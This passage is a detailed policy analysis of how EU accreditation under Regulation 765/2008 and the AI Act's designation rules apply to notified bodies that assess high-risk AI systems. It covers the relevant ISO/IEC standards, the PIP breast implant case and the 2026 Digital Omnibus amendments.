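# Accreditation under Regulation 765/2008 and the readiness of AI Act notified bodies

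## How EU accreditation vouches for the bodies that assess products

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps doctors read scans. Providers of some of these systems may sell them in the EU only after an independent organisation, called a notified body, has assessed them. Most notified bodies are commercial testing and certification firms. The EU checks such firms mainly through accreditation, in which a public body examines a firm and attests that it is competent for a specific activity.

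Accreditation is needed because a certificate doesn't show how carefully a product was assessed. A hospital that buys diagnostic software cannot tell whether the assessors ran serious tests or skimmed the paperwork, and neither can a regulator in another country who may never have heard of the assessment firm. Price doesn't help either, because a careless assessment is cheaper to produce and the certificate looks the same.

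Lifts and toys raise the same difficulty, and the EU settled on its present answer long before anyone drafted an AI law. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), traces that answer to a 2008 package of two acts. Decision 768/2008/EC sets out reference provisions for use in each product law, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) governs accreditation. Together they form the core of the New Legislative Framework, whose pattern the AI Act follows.

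### The chain from provider to Commission

A company that has built a system for reading emotions from faces might need an outside assessment. The company, called the provider, writes the technical documentation, sets up a quality management system and hires a conformity assessment body, an organisation that tests, inspects or certifies against set requirements. That body studies the documents and the system, then grants or refuses a certificate.

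Before a conformity assessment body assesses products, the national accreditation body (DAkkS in Germany, COFRAC in France) will usually have examined it. The accreditation body's assessors look at the firm's staff, methods and records, and often watch its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also examine one another through peer evaluations organised by their association, the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA).

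Accreditation covers a conformity assessment body's competence, but the body's legal power comes from a different office, the notifying authority, which each member state sets up or names. The authority designates the body under the AI Act and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission then lists the body in NANDO, its public database of notified bodies. Our emotion-recognition company may use the body for the assessment the Act requires only after this listing.

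An accreditation certificate is evidence that a firm can do certain work. Designation is permission to do that work under a particular law, and notification is the formal announcement that gives that permission effect across the EU. A firm with accreditation but no designation can still sell voluntary services, such as certifying a company's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, but it cannot carry out assessments for which the AI Act requires a notified body. A state may also designate a firm without accreditation if the state can prove the firm's competence some other way.

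### What Regulation 765/2008 requires

The Regulation deliberately limits accreditation to a "specific conformity assessment activity". A firm accredited to inspect lifts has not shown that it can assess face recognition systems, and it needs a separate decision to extend its scope to them.

Each member state must appoint a single national accreditation body or, if having its own makes no economic sense, rely on another state's as far as possible. The accreditation body exercises public authority even if it is legally a private organisation. It must operate on a not-for-profit basis, and it may not sell the services that conformity assessment bodies sell, advise those bodies, or own shares in them.

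Accreditation bodies also may not compete with each other. If testing firms could choose their accreditor, a lenient one would win business, so the European Parliament and Council made firms apply in their home country. Article 7 lets a firm apply abroad in three cases: if its country has no accreditation body and no arrangement to use another country's, if the home body does not accredit the activity in question, or if the home body has not passed peer evaluation for that activity. The last two could matter a good deal for AI because the field is new, and a firm whose national accreditor has no programme for AI assessment can apply abroad instead of waiting for one.

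The people at an accreditation body who decide on a certificate must be different from those who carried out the assessment. The body must have enough competent staff, and the member state must ensure it has the money and people for its tasks, including public-policy work that does not pay for itself.

After issuing a certificate, an accreditation body must monitor the firm and have a procedure for complaints about it. If the firm is no longer competent, or has seriously breached its obligations, the accreditation body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. Article 5 requires this within "a reasonable timeframe" but sets no fixed number of days. Firms can appeal against a decision or the failure to make one.

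European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) must publish the outcome of each peer evaluation and send it to every member state and the Commission. An accreditation body that passes is presumed to meet the Regulation's requirements, and national authorities throughout the EU must then accept its accreditation certificates and the attestations of the firms it has accredited. EA uses the slogan "accredited once, accepted everywhere" for this in *Relations with European Commission*.

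One worry is that the evaluators are colleagues who will be evaluated themselves, and all of them benefit from keeping mutual recognition in place. The Regulation provides some safeguards. The Commission and the member states oversee the peer evaluation rules, each state must monitor its own accreditation body at regular intervals, and industry and consumer groups have a right to take part in supervising the system, though not in individual evaluations. EA says that regular reports have confirmed the confidence everyone involved has in the system, but this claim deserves limited weight because EA is judging its own members' work.

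### Preferred, but not always compulsory

EU law treats accreditation as the preferred proof of competence, but whether an assessment body needs it depends on the law and the country. European co-operation for Accreditation's *Directory of European legislations and EU schemes with provisions to accreditation* (2025) marks accreditation as mandatory or voluntary for each law where the distinction applies. It lists accreditation as voluntary for both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Under the AI Act, member states may have their national accreditation body assess and monitor notified bodies, and a national regulator can make accreditation compulsory even where the EU legislator has not. The directory dates from July 2025, a year before the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the AI Act's rules on notified bodies.

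Other laws make accreditation mandatory. Under the EU's carbon border levy, for instance, the verifiers who check the emissions embedded in imported steel or cement must be accredited.

Under Article 5 of the Regulation, a member state that chooses not to use accreditation must give the Commission and the other member states all the documentary evidence they need to verify the competence of the bodies it has chosen. A certificate from a peer-evaluated accreditation body provides this evidence in a single document, which is a strong practical reason to use one. EA has also tried to make certificates comparable by recommending a preferred standard for each assessment procedure. Even so, two notified bodies in different countries could receive the same legal powers under the AI Act after quite different examinations.

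### Which AI systems need a notified body

Most high-risk AI systems will never be assessed by a notified body. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. For nearly all of them, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks its own system against the Act's requirements, draws up a declaration and affixes the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules.

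Biometrics is the exception within Annex III. The category covers remote identification of people, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition, where the Act allows them. A provider of such a system may use internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards made at the Commission's request) or common specifications (technical rules the Commission writes itself). If neither exists, or if the provider has applied the standards only in part, it must use the Annex VII procedure, in which a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. How many biometric providers need a notified body therefore depends heavily on whether the standards are ready. If none are in place when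 these rules start to apply in December 2027, every provider in the category needs an outside assessment.

The other group consists of Annex I Section A products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, whose own safety laws apply together with the AI Act. If the product's safety law requires a third-party assessment, as EU medical device law does for all but the lowest-risk software, the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of the same procedure. If that law lets the manufacturer self-certify, the AI Act does not add a requirement to use a notified body. The high-risk rules apply to these products from August 2028.

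### Assessors who live on their clients' fees

Providers choose and pay their notified body. Critics see a conflict of interest, since a strict assessor risks losing the client to a more lenient one. The AI Act does little to limit providers' choice, because a provider who needs the Annex VII procedure may use any body notified for it.

Defenders of the system have two replies, the first of which is that notified bodies must follow independence rules. Under Article 31 of the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its staff may have helped to design the system, and they may not do consultancy work that would compromise their judgement. Decision 768/2008/EC, the template for EU product laws, also includes a clause that bars assessment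 bodies from tying the pay of managers and assessors to the number or results of assessments.

The other reply is that the accreditor monitors the testing firms. Although these firms also pay for accreditation, the conflict of interest is weaker at this level because the accreditation body is a non-profit with a national monopoly. A firm that resents a harsh finding normally cannot switch to another accreditor.

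In March 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer in the south of France, had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants, which bore the CE marking. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had been assessing PIP's quality system since 1997. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants themselves. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits, and in 2013 a French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

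Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the silicone. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical device law of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left liability towards patients to national law, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

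PIP lied to TÜV Rheinland as it lied to everyone else, and none of this shows that fees corrupted the assessor. A weaker form of the objection still holds. Surprise visits and laboratory tests cost money and annoy clients, so a firm that competes for business has little reason to do more than the law requires, which in PIP's case was too little.

The PIP case also weakens the replies. TÜV Rheinland had no stake in PIP and had not designed its implants, so independence rules of this kind would have changed nothing. Accreditation in its present form can't take much of the blame, because Regulation 765/2008 took effect only in January 2010, a few weeks before the fraud came to light. Still, it is doubtful that an accreditor would have caught the problem, because accreditors check whether a firm carries out the required procedure competently, and a firm can do that even when the procedure requires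 little. A public regulator finally exposed PIP by inspecting its factory.

The EU responded to the PIP case by adding checks to the procedure. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. The AI Act adopts only part of this. Annex VII, as adopted in 2024, provides for periodic audits and requires a notified body to run its own tests if it is dissatisfied with the provider's, but it does not require unannounced visits. A provider who showed the assessor one model and sold another would be repeating PIP's deception, and the chance of catching it would depend a lot on how far the notified body chose to use its testing powers.

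### A revision that has not yet arrived

The Commission plans to revise the framework, including Regulation 765/2008. It held a public consultation in late 2025, and one of the aims, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025), was to deal more effectively with shortcomings in notified bodies' practices. According to a paper circulated in the Council of the EU (2026), a European Product Act is expected to merge the revised framework with the rules on market surveillance, the checks that public authorities make on products already on sale. A revised regulation on standardisation would accompany the Act.

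The same paper gave the third quarter of 2026 as the date for the proposal. By September the expected date was 6 October, according to *Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026), which relied on a draft that Euronews had obtained. The October date passed too. On 25 November, *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* (Soares, 2026) described the Act as delayed and gave no new date.

The leaked details mostly concern cheap imports. The draft would make online marketplaces liable for illegal products in some circumstances, strengthen enforcement at EU level and charge importers a fee to help pay for market surveillance. More money for public inspectors would at least strengthen the kind of check that caught PIP. Tanti mentions no change to accreditation or the supervision of notified bodies, so it is unclear whether the draft still pursues the consultation's aim.

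Regulation 765/2008 is unlikely to change quickly. The Commission proposed the 2008 package in February 2007, the legislators adopted it 17 months later, and the accreditation rules took effect in January 2010. At that speed, a proposal made in early 2027 would become law in mid-2028. Firms that want to be ready for the first high-risk deadline in December 2027 will probably have to seek accreditation under the current regulation.

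## The standards an AI assessment body is accredited against

Regulation 765/2008 bases accreditation on harmonised standards that describe how a competent testing or certification firm works. Separate standards for providers cover how to build a safe AI system.

The standards for assessment firms belong to the EN ISO/IEC 17000 series. Under Article 32 of the AI Act, a firm that meets the relevant standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, as far as the standards cover them. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four standards as relevant to AI. Its authors all work at DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but write in their own names.

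### What each standard tests

Four kinds of firm could examine a commercial system that spots banned fans in a football crowd, and each would look at something different.

Testing laboratories are accredited against EN ISO/IEC 17025. The accreditor checks that a lab's methods are valid, its equipment works and its results are reliable. Such a lab would measure, for example, how often a facial recognition system mistakes one face for another. It reports the results and usually leaves the decision about the product to someone else.

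Under EN ISO/IEC 17020, an inspection body examines a particular item and judges whether it meets the requirements. A typical example is checking a newly installed lift before anyone uses it. Much of this work depends on professional judgement, so the accreditor looks closely at what the inspectors know about the product.

EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for firms that certify management systems. Their auditors examine who is responsible for what in an organisation, which procedures exist, and whether staff follow them. The accreditor checks that the auditors are competent and that the firm plans its audits properly and returns for follow-up visits. Such a firm could certify our company without running the face recognition system.

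The fourth standard, EN ISO/IEC 17065, covers firms that certify products, processes and services. The firm evaluates the product, and then someone who took no part in the evaluation reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate. Under clause 6.2, a product certifier must meet the relevant parts of 17025 when it runs tests, 17020 when it inspects, and 17021-1 when it audits.

### Why EA chose product certification

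The AI Act doesn't specify which of these standards a firm needs for the Annex VII procedure. Most EU product laws don't specify one either, and accreditors in different countries used to choose different standards. According to EA's report on accreditation for notification (EA, 2026, updated in May), this meant that authorities could not compare accreditations and that firms competing for the same work had different costs. EA therefore had experts from the national accreditation bodies pick one preferred standard for each procedure in each law.

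EA chose 17065 for Annex VII because it considers the procedure "more than just a QMS [quality management system] audit". The notified body also assesses the technical documentation, and EA counts that assessment as product certification. EA treats Annex VII as equivalent to Module H1, a procedure in the EU's 2008 template for product laws that combines an audit of the manufacturer's quality system with an examination of the product's design.

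Some respondents to EA's surveys objected to its frequent choice of 17065, saying that the standard covers neither testing nor the professional judgement that assessors often need. EA could point to clause 6.2 for testing. It conceded that 17065 does not specifically mention judgement, but argued that the general requirement for competent staff covers it. This second reply is weaker because it leaves each accreditor to decide how much judgement to look for. AI assessments need judgement because some parts, such as checking whether a human operator can really overrule the system, have no numerical pass mark.

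Accreditors have had to use the "preferred" standards since April 2023, unless a notifying authority has published a different choice. The authorities remain free to choose, as EA (2020) stated in its rules for accreditors. EA revised those rules in June 2026, and in a supplement EA (2026) lists 17065 as the "obligatory" standard for Annex VII. The supplement rules out 17025, along with the standards for certifying people and for verifying claims, so a firm accredited only as a laboratory cannot qualify. It does not rule out 17020 or 17021-1, which seems to leave room for a member state to choose one of those. Accreditors have until 25 June 2027 to apply the new requirements, according to *Notified bodies*, a notice from the Italian accreditation body Accredia.

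The supplement also lists skills that accreditors must check whichever standard they use. For Annex VII, EA lists making sound certification decisions and auditing quality systems. For the type examination in the Cyber Resilience Act, it lists decision-making, product knowledge and testing. It is odd that EA requires separate checks on product knowledge and testing for a firm assessing a router but not for one assessing AI. The practical effect may be small, since accreditors must apply 17065 in full, including clause 6.2, and must also check the AI Act's own requirements for notified bodies. But nothing in EA's list would prompt an accreditor to check whether the firm understands machine learning.

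### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary standard for AI management systems, appeared in December 2023. A company that adopts it decides which of its activities to cover, assesses their risks, selects controls and reviews whether they work. A certifier then audits this work and issues a certificate.

Certifiers doing this work fall under 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. It requires auditors to know about AI as well as auditing. It also governs how long an audit should take, which limits a certifier's ability to undercut rivals by sending auditors for fewer days. The standard addresses the scope of certification too, so that a company can't have its customer service chatbot audited and then imply that the certificate covers its medical software.

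The EU's mutual recognition rules cover accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 only if it comes from a peer-evaluated national accreditation body. UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States are outside that system. Accreditation from either may satisfy a certifier's commercial customers, and the certifier could submit it to a notifying authority as supporting evidence, but the authority need not treat it as accreditation under EU law.

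A 42001 certificate does not show that an AI system complies with the AI Act, even if the best accreditor accredited the body that issued it. The certificate covers an organisation, and a well-run organisation can still sell a face recognition system that performs badly on dark skin. The management system also differs from the quality management system in Article 17 of the Act. Under 42001, a company largely sets its own objectives and chooses controls to suit them, whereas Article 17 prescribes what the provider's system must contain, including a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for reporting serious incidents, and monitoring of products already in use.

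According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 only partly matched what the Act requires. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard for Article 17, EN 18286. Older articles call it prEN 18286, with "pr" marking a draft. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

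A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet Article 17. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* notes that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can combine it with EN 18286 rather than start again. EN 18286 also gives notified bodies a common basis for auditing providers. It does not cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, such as those on accuracy and the quality of training data.

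### A 42001 certifier turns to face recognition

A certifier with EU accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 may want to assess remote biometric identification systems, like the one at the football ground, under Annex VII of the AI Act. Much of its auditing experience would be useful, but the rest of the work would be new to it.

| Part of the job | What carries over | What the firm must still prove |
|---|---|---|
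| Auditing the quality management system | Audit planning, management of auditors, follow-up audits | Its auditors can apply Article 17 and EN 18286 |
| Examining the technical documentation | General knowledge of AI | Its staff can judge evidence about biometric data, accuracy and human oversight |
| Testing | Very little | It can run adequate tests when the provider's own tests fall short |
| Deciding on certificates | Practice in separating auditors from decision-makers | It meets 17065 in full, including the rules for reviewing evidence about a product |
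| Independence | Existing safeguards against conflicts of interest | It meets the AI Act's own rules, including the limits on consultancy |

EA takes the auditing skills it requires for Annex VII from 17021-1, which the certifier already meets. EA's 2020 rules let a certifier prove these skills through a separate accreditation that covers the relevant scope. An accreditor could reasonably object that auditing against 42001 differs from auditing against Article 17, so the certifier should expect its existing accreditation to count as only part of the proof.

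Technical knowledge is the harder part. Suppose a provider reports that its system wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. An auditor can confirm that the provider measured this rate and recorded it properly. But checking 40,000 spectators against a list of 500 banned fans takes 20 million comparisons, which at that rate would produce about 2,000 false matches in an afternoon. A product assessor has to recognise this and ask whether the stewards could cope with that many.

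Accreditors normally watch a firm at work before they accredit it, but a firm can't do real Annex VII assessments until it is a notified body, and for that it will usually need accreditation. In 2020, EA addressed this by allowing accreditors to watch a comparable case or a simulated exercise for a first accreditation. The accreditor may also grant accreditation on condition that the firm reports its first clients, in which case the firm may not issue accredited certificates until the accreditor has watched it work.

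An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be a poor substitute for the comparable case. Under the 2020 rules, only an H1 assessment can demonstrate competence for Module H1, because simpler procedures omit part of the work. EA also thought it "highly unlikely" that an accreditor could effectively cover two different laws in one such visit. Our certifier would probably do better to stage a full mock assessment of a biometric system, with real documentation and a real test set.

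### AI inside lifts, boats and radios

Most of the safety laws for Annex I Section A products draw on the 2008 template's modules, which are labelled A to H. In Module B, for example, a notified body examines a specimen or design of the product, and in Module H it audits the manufacturer's quality system.

EA prefers 17065 for most of these procedures as well. The main exception is Module H, for which it often prefers 17021-1 and also requires auditors to have specific product knowledge. It does so for radio equipment, recreational boats, pressure equipment and safety components for lifts. EA defines product knowledge as the ability to make professional judgements about product requirements, and tests it using clauses from the inspection standard.

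Jacobs and colleagues count three further cases in which EA prefers 17020:

- supervised product testing for boats (Module A1)
- random checks on pressure equipment (Module A2)
- the final inspection of lifts

The May 2026 report contains another that they do not count, Module C1 for boats, in which the notified body mainly inspects exhaust emissions. EA's references to 17020 will soon need updating in any case. For most notified body work, EA accepts only "Type A" (fully independent) inspection bodies, but according to Accredia's *Revisions of accreditation regulations of certification and inspection department* (2026), the 2026 edition of 17020 abolishes these types.

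EA also names 17065 as the preferred standard for medical devices, but acknowledges that authorities do not use accreditation to establish the competence of notified bodies in that field.

### Checking the company or checking the system

Jacobs and colleagues argue that these sectoral procedures can miss an important check when a product contains AI, namely an audit of the provider's quality management system. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the notified body had to examine the AI system's technical documentation as part of the product assessment, but the provider's quality management system had to be audited only if the product's own law called for a quality system audit. A product that went through Module B and then the manufacturer's own production checks could therefore reach the market without this audit.

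They think this gap matters more for AI than for ordinary products. A system that keeps learning may behave differently a year after the assessment, and an opaque system may surprise people even if it never changes. A single examination can't settle whether such a system is safe. Much depends on how the provider monitors it and responds when something goes wrong, so they want notified bodies to assess the provider's organisation and keep checking it.

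Many AI systems stop learning before they go on sale, which weakens the part of the argument about changing behaviour but doesn't defeat it. A model that stays the same can still perform worse when a hospital buys a different scanner or begins to treat a different group of patients, and the provider will notice only if it monitors the model's performance.

The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI would have filled this gap by adding an assessment of the quality management system, but it would also have deleted the provisions on technical documentation. Under Module H, a notified body could then have audited the company without examining the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would merely "invert" the weakness. Their article discusses only the proposal, although it appeared on 17 July 2026, after the legislators had adopted the final law but a week before that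 law was published.

The final law avoids both problems. Article 43(3), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the sectoral procedure and adds these parts of Annex VII:

- **Point 3:** the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system.
- **Points 4.3 to 4.5:** it examines the technical documentation, and can get access to training data and, as a last resort, to the model itself. If the provider's tests are inadequate, it runs its own.
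- **Point 4.6, fifth paragraph:** if the training data break the rules, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
- **Point 5:** the notified body returns for periodic audits and may test the system again.

A notified body must now examine both the company and the AI system, whichever module the product's law prescribes. This is close to what Jacobs and colleagues asked for, but it helps only where a notified body takes part. Some product laws let manufacturers do without one if they apply harmonised standards, and the amended article keeps that option if the standards also cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

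It also leaves a gap that the authors call highly problematic. Most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even when the risk is high. AI used as a safety component in such a device therefore doesn't count as high-risk under the product route, and the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to it.

### Do EA's exceptions still fit?

EA updated its report in May 2026 and approved the supplement in June. The legislators adopted the new Article 43(3) in July, and some of EA's choices now look out of date.

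EA chose 17065 for Annex VII because the notified body examines technical documentation as well as a quality system. Every Module H assessment of a high-risk AI system now covers both too, so by EA's reasoning 17065 is also the better fit there. Jacobs and colleagues consider 17021-1 adequate once EA adds product knowledge. That may be true if the knowledge includes AI, but an expert in radio equipment may not know how to examine a training dataset.

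Inspection bodies have the opposite problem, since accreditation to 17020 does not show that they can audit a quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this does no harm in their three cases. They say that Modules A1 and A2 don't require a third party, so the products concerned are not high-risk. They add that the third case, the final inspection of lifts, can only accompany Module H1, for which EA prefers 17065.

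Their own appendix undermines two of these answers. Module A1 normally lets a manufacturer use its own accredited test facility, but according to the appendix, the law on recreational boats excludes this option, so the tests fall to a notified body. The appendix also pairs the final inspection of lifts with Module B as well as with H1, so a lift could go through a design examination and a final inspection without either procedure requiring a quality system audit.

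Module B raises the same difficulty for many more products. EA's 2020 rules require a firm doing type examinations under 17065 to show skills in testing and product knowledge, but do not list auditing quality systems among the additional skills. For a lift with an AI safety component, Article 43(3) now requires the firm to do that audit too. A careful accreditor should check for this skill anyway, because EA has a general rule that firms must also meet the requirements of the law itself. But EA drew up its tables because accreditors had interpreted the laws differently when left to do so themselves.

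## How a body is designated under the AI Act

Even an accredited firm must be designated by its member state's notifying authority before it can carry out the assessments that the AI Act requires. The rules on notification have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Notification*, a guide from Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal regulator for telecoms and other networks. But Team-NB, an association of medical device notified bodies, thinks procedures might not begin until early 2027.

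The duties that create work for notified bodies apply later still, from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I Section A products.

### From application to listing

A firm must apply in its home member state, as it normally must for accreditation. Under Article 29, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the firm describes the procedures it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It must attach an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, all the documents the authority needs to verify that it meets Article 31 and to monitor it afterwards. A firm that is already a notified body under another EU law adds the documents from that designation.

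The authority then assesses the firm against Article 31. The officials who do the assessment cannot also take the final decision. Articles 28 to 30 set no deadline for the assessment, which will probably take longer than all the other stages.

If the firm passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through the Commission's electronic tool. According to the text of Article 30 on ai-act-law.eu, they then have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. The firm may start work only if nobody objects. If somebody does, the Commission consults the member states concerned and the firm, then decides whether the authorisation is justified.

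Under Article 35 of the Act, the Commission gives each notified body a single identification number, even if the body works under several laws. It also publishes a list in NANDO of the bodies and their permitted activities.

The shorter objection period saves a firm with an accreditation certificate about six weeks. For a firm to begin work on 2 December 2027, its authority must notify it by 18 November if it has a certificate, or by 2 October if it does not. The certificate probably saves more time at the assessment stage, because the authority can rely on the accreditation body's earlier work.

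Article 29 refers to an accreditation certificate attesting that the firm meets the requirements of Article 31, so EN ISO/IEC 17065 accreditation for certifying routers would not help a product certifier here.

### What Article 31 demands

The independence rules go beyond the bans on consultancy and on helping to design the system under assessment. The amended text, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 31*, also bars a notified body, its top managers and its assessors from direct involvement in the development, sale or even "use" of any high-risk AI system.

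The word "use" could cause trouble because software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and a large testing firm may well recruit with it. Another paragraph allows notified bodies to use "assessed" high-risk systems that they need for their operations. But providers of hiring software check their own products, so the exception helps only if such a check counts as an assessment. A sensible authority would probably allow this use, since a firm's recruitment software has little effect on how it judges a face recognition system.

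The firm must have "permanent availability" of enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific personnel. They must have experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The wording seems to allow experts on retainer as well as full-time employees, provided the firm can always call on them.

A notified body may also use subcontractors, such as an outside laboratory to test a face recognition system, but someone on its own staff must be able to judge whether the laboratory did the tests properly.

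A notified body also needs suitable cybersecurity, rules on confidentiality, and liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. It must keep up with the relevant standards and take account of a provider's size and the complexity of its system.

Article 31 sets no minimum number of staff, required degree or minimum years of experience, so one authority might accept a firm with two machine learning engineers and another might reject it. When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, it announced plans for guidelines on the competences of assessment bodies and the procedure for designating them. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the AI Office would develop several sets of guidelines during 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the guidelines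 on designation.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has issued guidance on the technical competence that firms need to assess the security of digital products under the Cyber Resilience Act, according to CADE's *ENISA outlines competence requirements for Cyber Resilience Act notified bodies*. Firms that want to assess AI systems have less guidance, but the notifying authorities can at least compare their approaches in a standing sub-group of the AI Board, the committee through which member states coordinate their work on the AI Act. The AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups* describes the sub-group as a platform for exchanges about notified bodies.

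### Who examines the firm

Under Article 28(2), a member state may leave the assessment and monitoring of firms to its national accreditation body. The European Commission's *Article 28* adds that the accreditation body must do this in accordance with Regulation 765/2008. The firm would first go through accreditation. The notifying authority would then decide whether to designate it and would notify the Commission.

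This arrangement makes good sense because accreditation bodies already have experienced assessors and undergo peer evaluation. A ministry that did the job itself would have to hire people who understand both AI and auditing, perhaps to examine only a few firms.

The drawback is that the authority may come to depend on an examination it cannot judge. To prevent this, the Act requires authorities to have enough competent staff of their own, with expertise where applicable in information technology, AI and law, including fundamental rights. The European Commission asked member states in a questionnaire how their authorities meet this requirement.

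In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur expected the authorities that already deal with notified bodies for products such as medical devices to take on the AI work too, unless the government or legislature decided otherwise. The agency itself would handle AI in radio equipment. Germany has since passed the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundestag, 2026), a law of 22 July that determines the competent authorities. A week later, the agency announced in *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) that it was taking on a central role with immediate effect.

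Italy chose a more centralised model. Its AI law (Law No 132 of September 2025) put AgID, the government's digital agency, in charge of assessing, notifying and monitoring the bodies that check AI systems.

In its guide to conformity assessment, Spain's national AI agency, AESIA (2025), defines a notifying authority as the public body responsible for assessment, designation and notification. This is the Act's basic model, and it leaves open whether Spain will give the assessment work to its accreditation body, ENAC.

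### Codes for what a body may assess

Designation covers only certain kinds of AI. In July 2026 the European Union added Annex XIV to the Act. The annex lists 22 codes that firms must use in their applications and authorities must use in their notifications.

| Group | What the codes describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIP (11 codes) | The product law that applies | 0104 lifts, 0106 radio equipment, 0111 medical devices |
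| AIB (3 codes) | The type of biometric system | 0201 remote identification, 0202 categorisation, 0203 emotion recognition |
| AIH (8 codes) | The underlying technology | 0201 structured data, 0204 images and video, 0301 generative AI |

A certifier combines a product or biometric code with one or more technology codes. To assess face recognition at football grounds, it would probably apply for AIB 0201 and AIH 0204.

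The technology codes are broad. AIH 0204 covers both software that detects tumours in scans and a camera that detects people in a lift doorway. Suppose a firm holds the codes for both lifts and medical devices and has shown that it can assess medical imaging software. Annex XIV does not make clear whether AIH 0204 also lets the firm assess the lift camera. A careful authority would specify this in the notification.

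Some systems will also change in ways that their notified body's codes don't cover. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies, including AI agents, and the Commission can change the list of codes by delegated act. But if a client adds a generative model to an existing product, the notified body may need a wider designation before it can assess the new version.

The product codes start at 0102 because the legislators moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI requirements for machinery will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must amend through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Firms that assess only machinery therefore don't need designation under the AI Act.

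The Commission must carry over the relevant requirements for AI systems and certain duties of their providers, such as quality management and incident reporting. It does not have to carry over Article 31, so the Machinery Regulation's own rules on competence will determine whether a machinery assessor needs AI specialists.

### When the Commission hires the assessor

The 2026 amendments also create a separate route for some AI systems supervised by the AI Office. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, with several exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment.

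The Commission must entrust the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. A likely case is a company that develops a general-purpose model and uses it to build an emotion recognition system. The company would apply to the Commission instead of hiring an assessor directly.

Having the Commission assign the work to a notified body weakens the conflict of interest that arises when providers choose their own assessors. The provider still pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly, so the body would gain little from being lenient. This route will probably cover few systems, because most high-risk systems need no outside assessment and the rule on systems that a provider builds on its own model excludes AI in Annex I products.

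### One application, if the product law allows it

Many firms that want to assess AI in products are already designated under the laws for those products. The 2026 amendments let them submit a single application and undergo a unified assessment covering both the product law and the AI Act. The authorities responsible for the two laws must cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication.

However, under the new Article 28(8), the procedure exists only where the product law itself provides for it. The European Commission described its original proposal without this condition. Recital 17 of the final law gives the two medical device regulations as examples, but those date from 2017, seven years before the AI Act. Unless legislators amend such laws to add a joint procedure, the new right may be of little use.

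Two other simplifications apply regardless of the product law. A firm designated under several Section A laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and the resulting designation covers all of those laws. Any notified body may reuse documents from its existing designations to support and speed up its application.

### A notified body for software that reads scans

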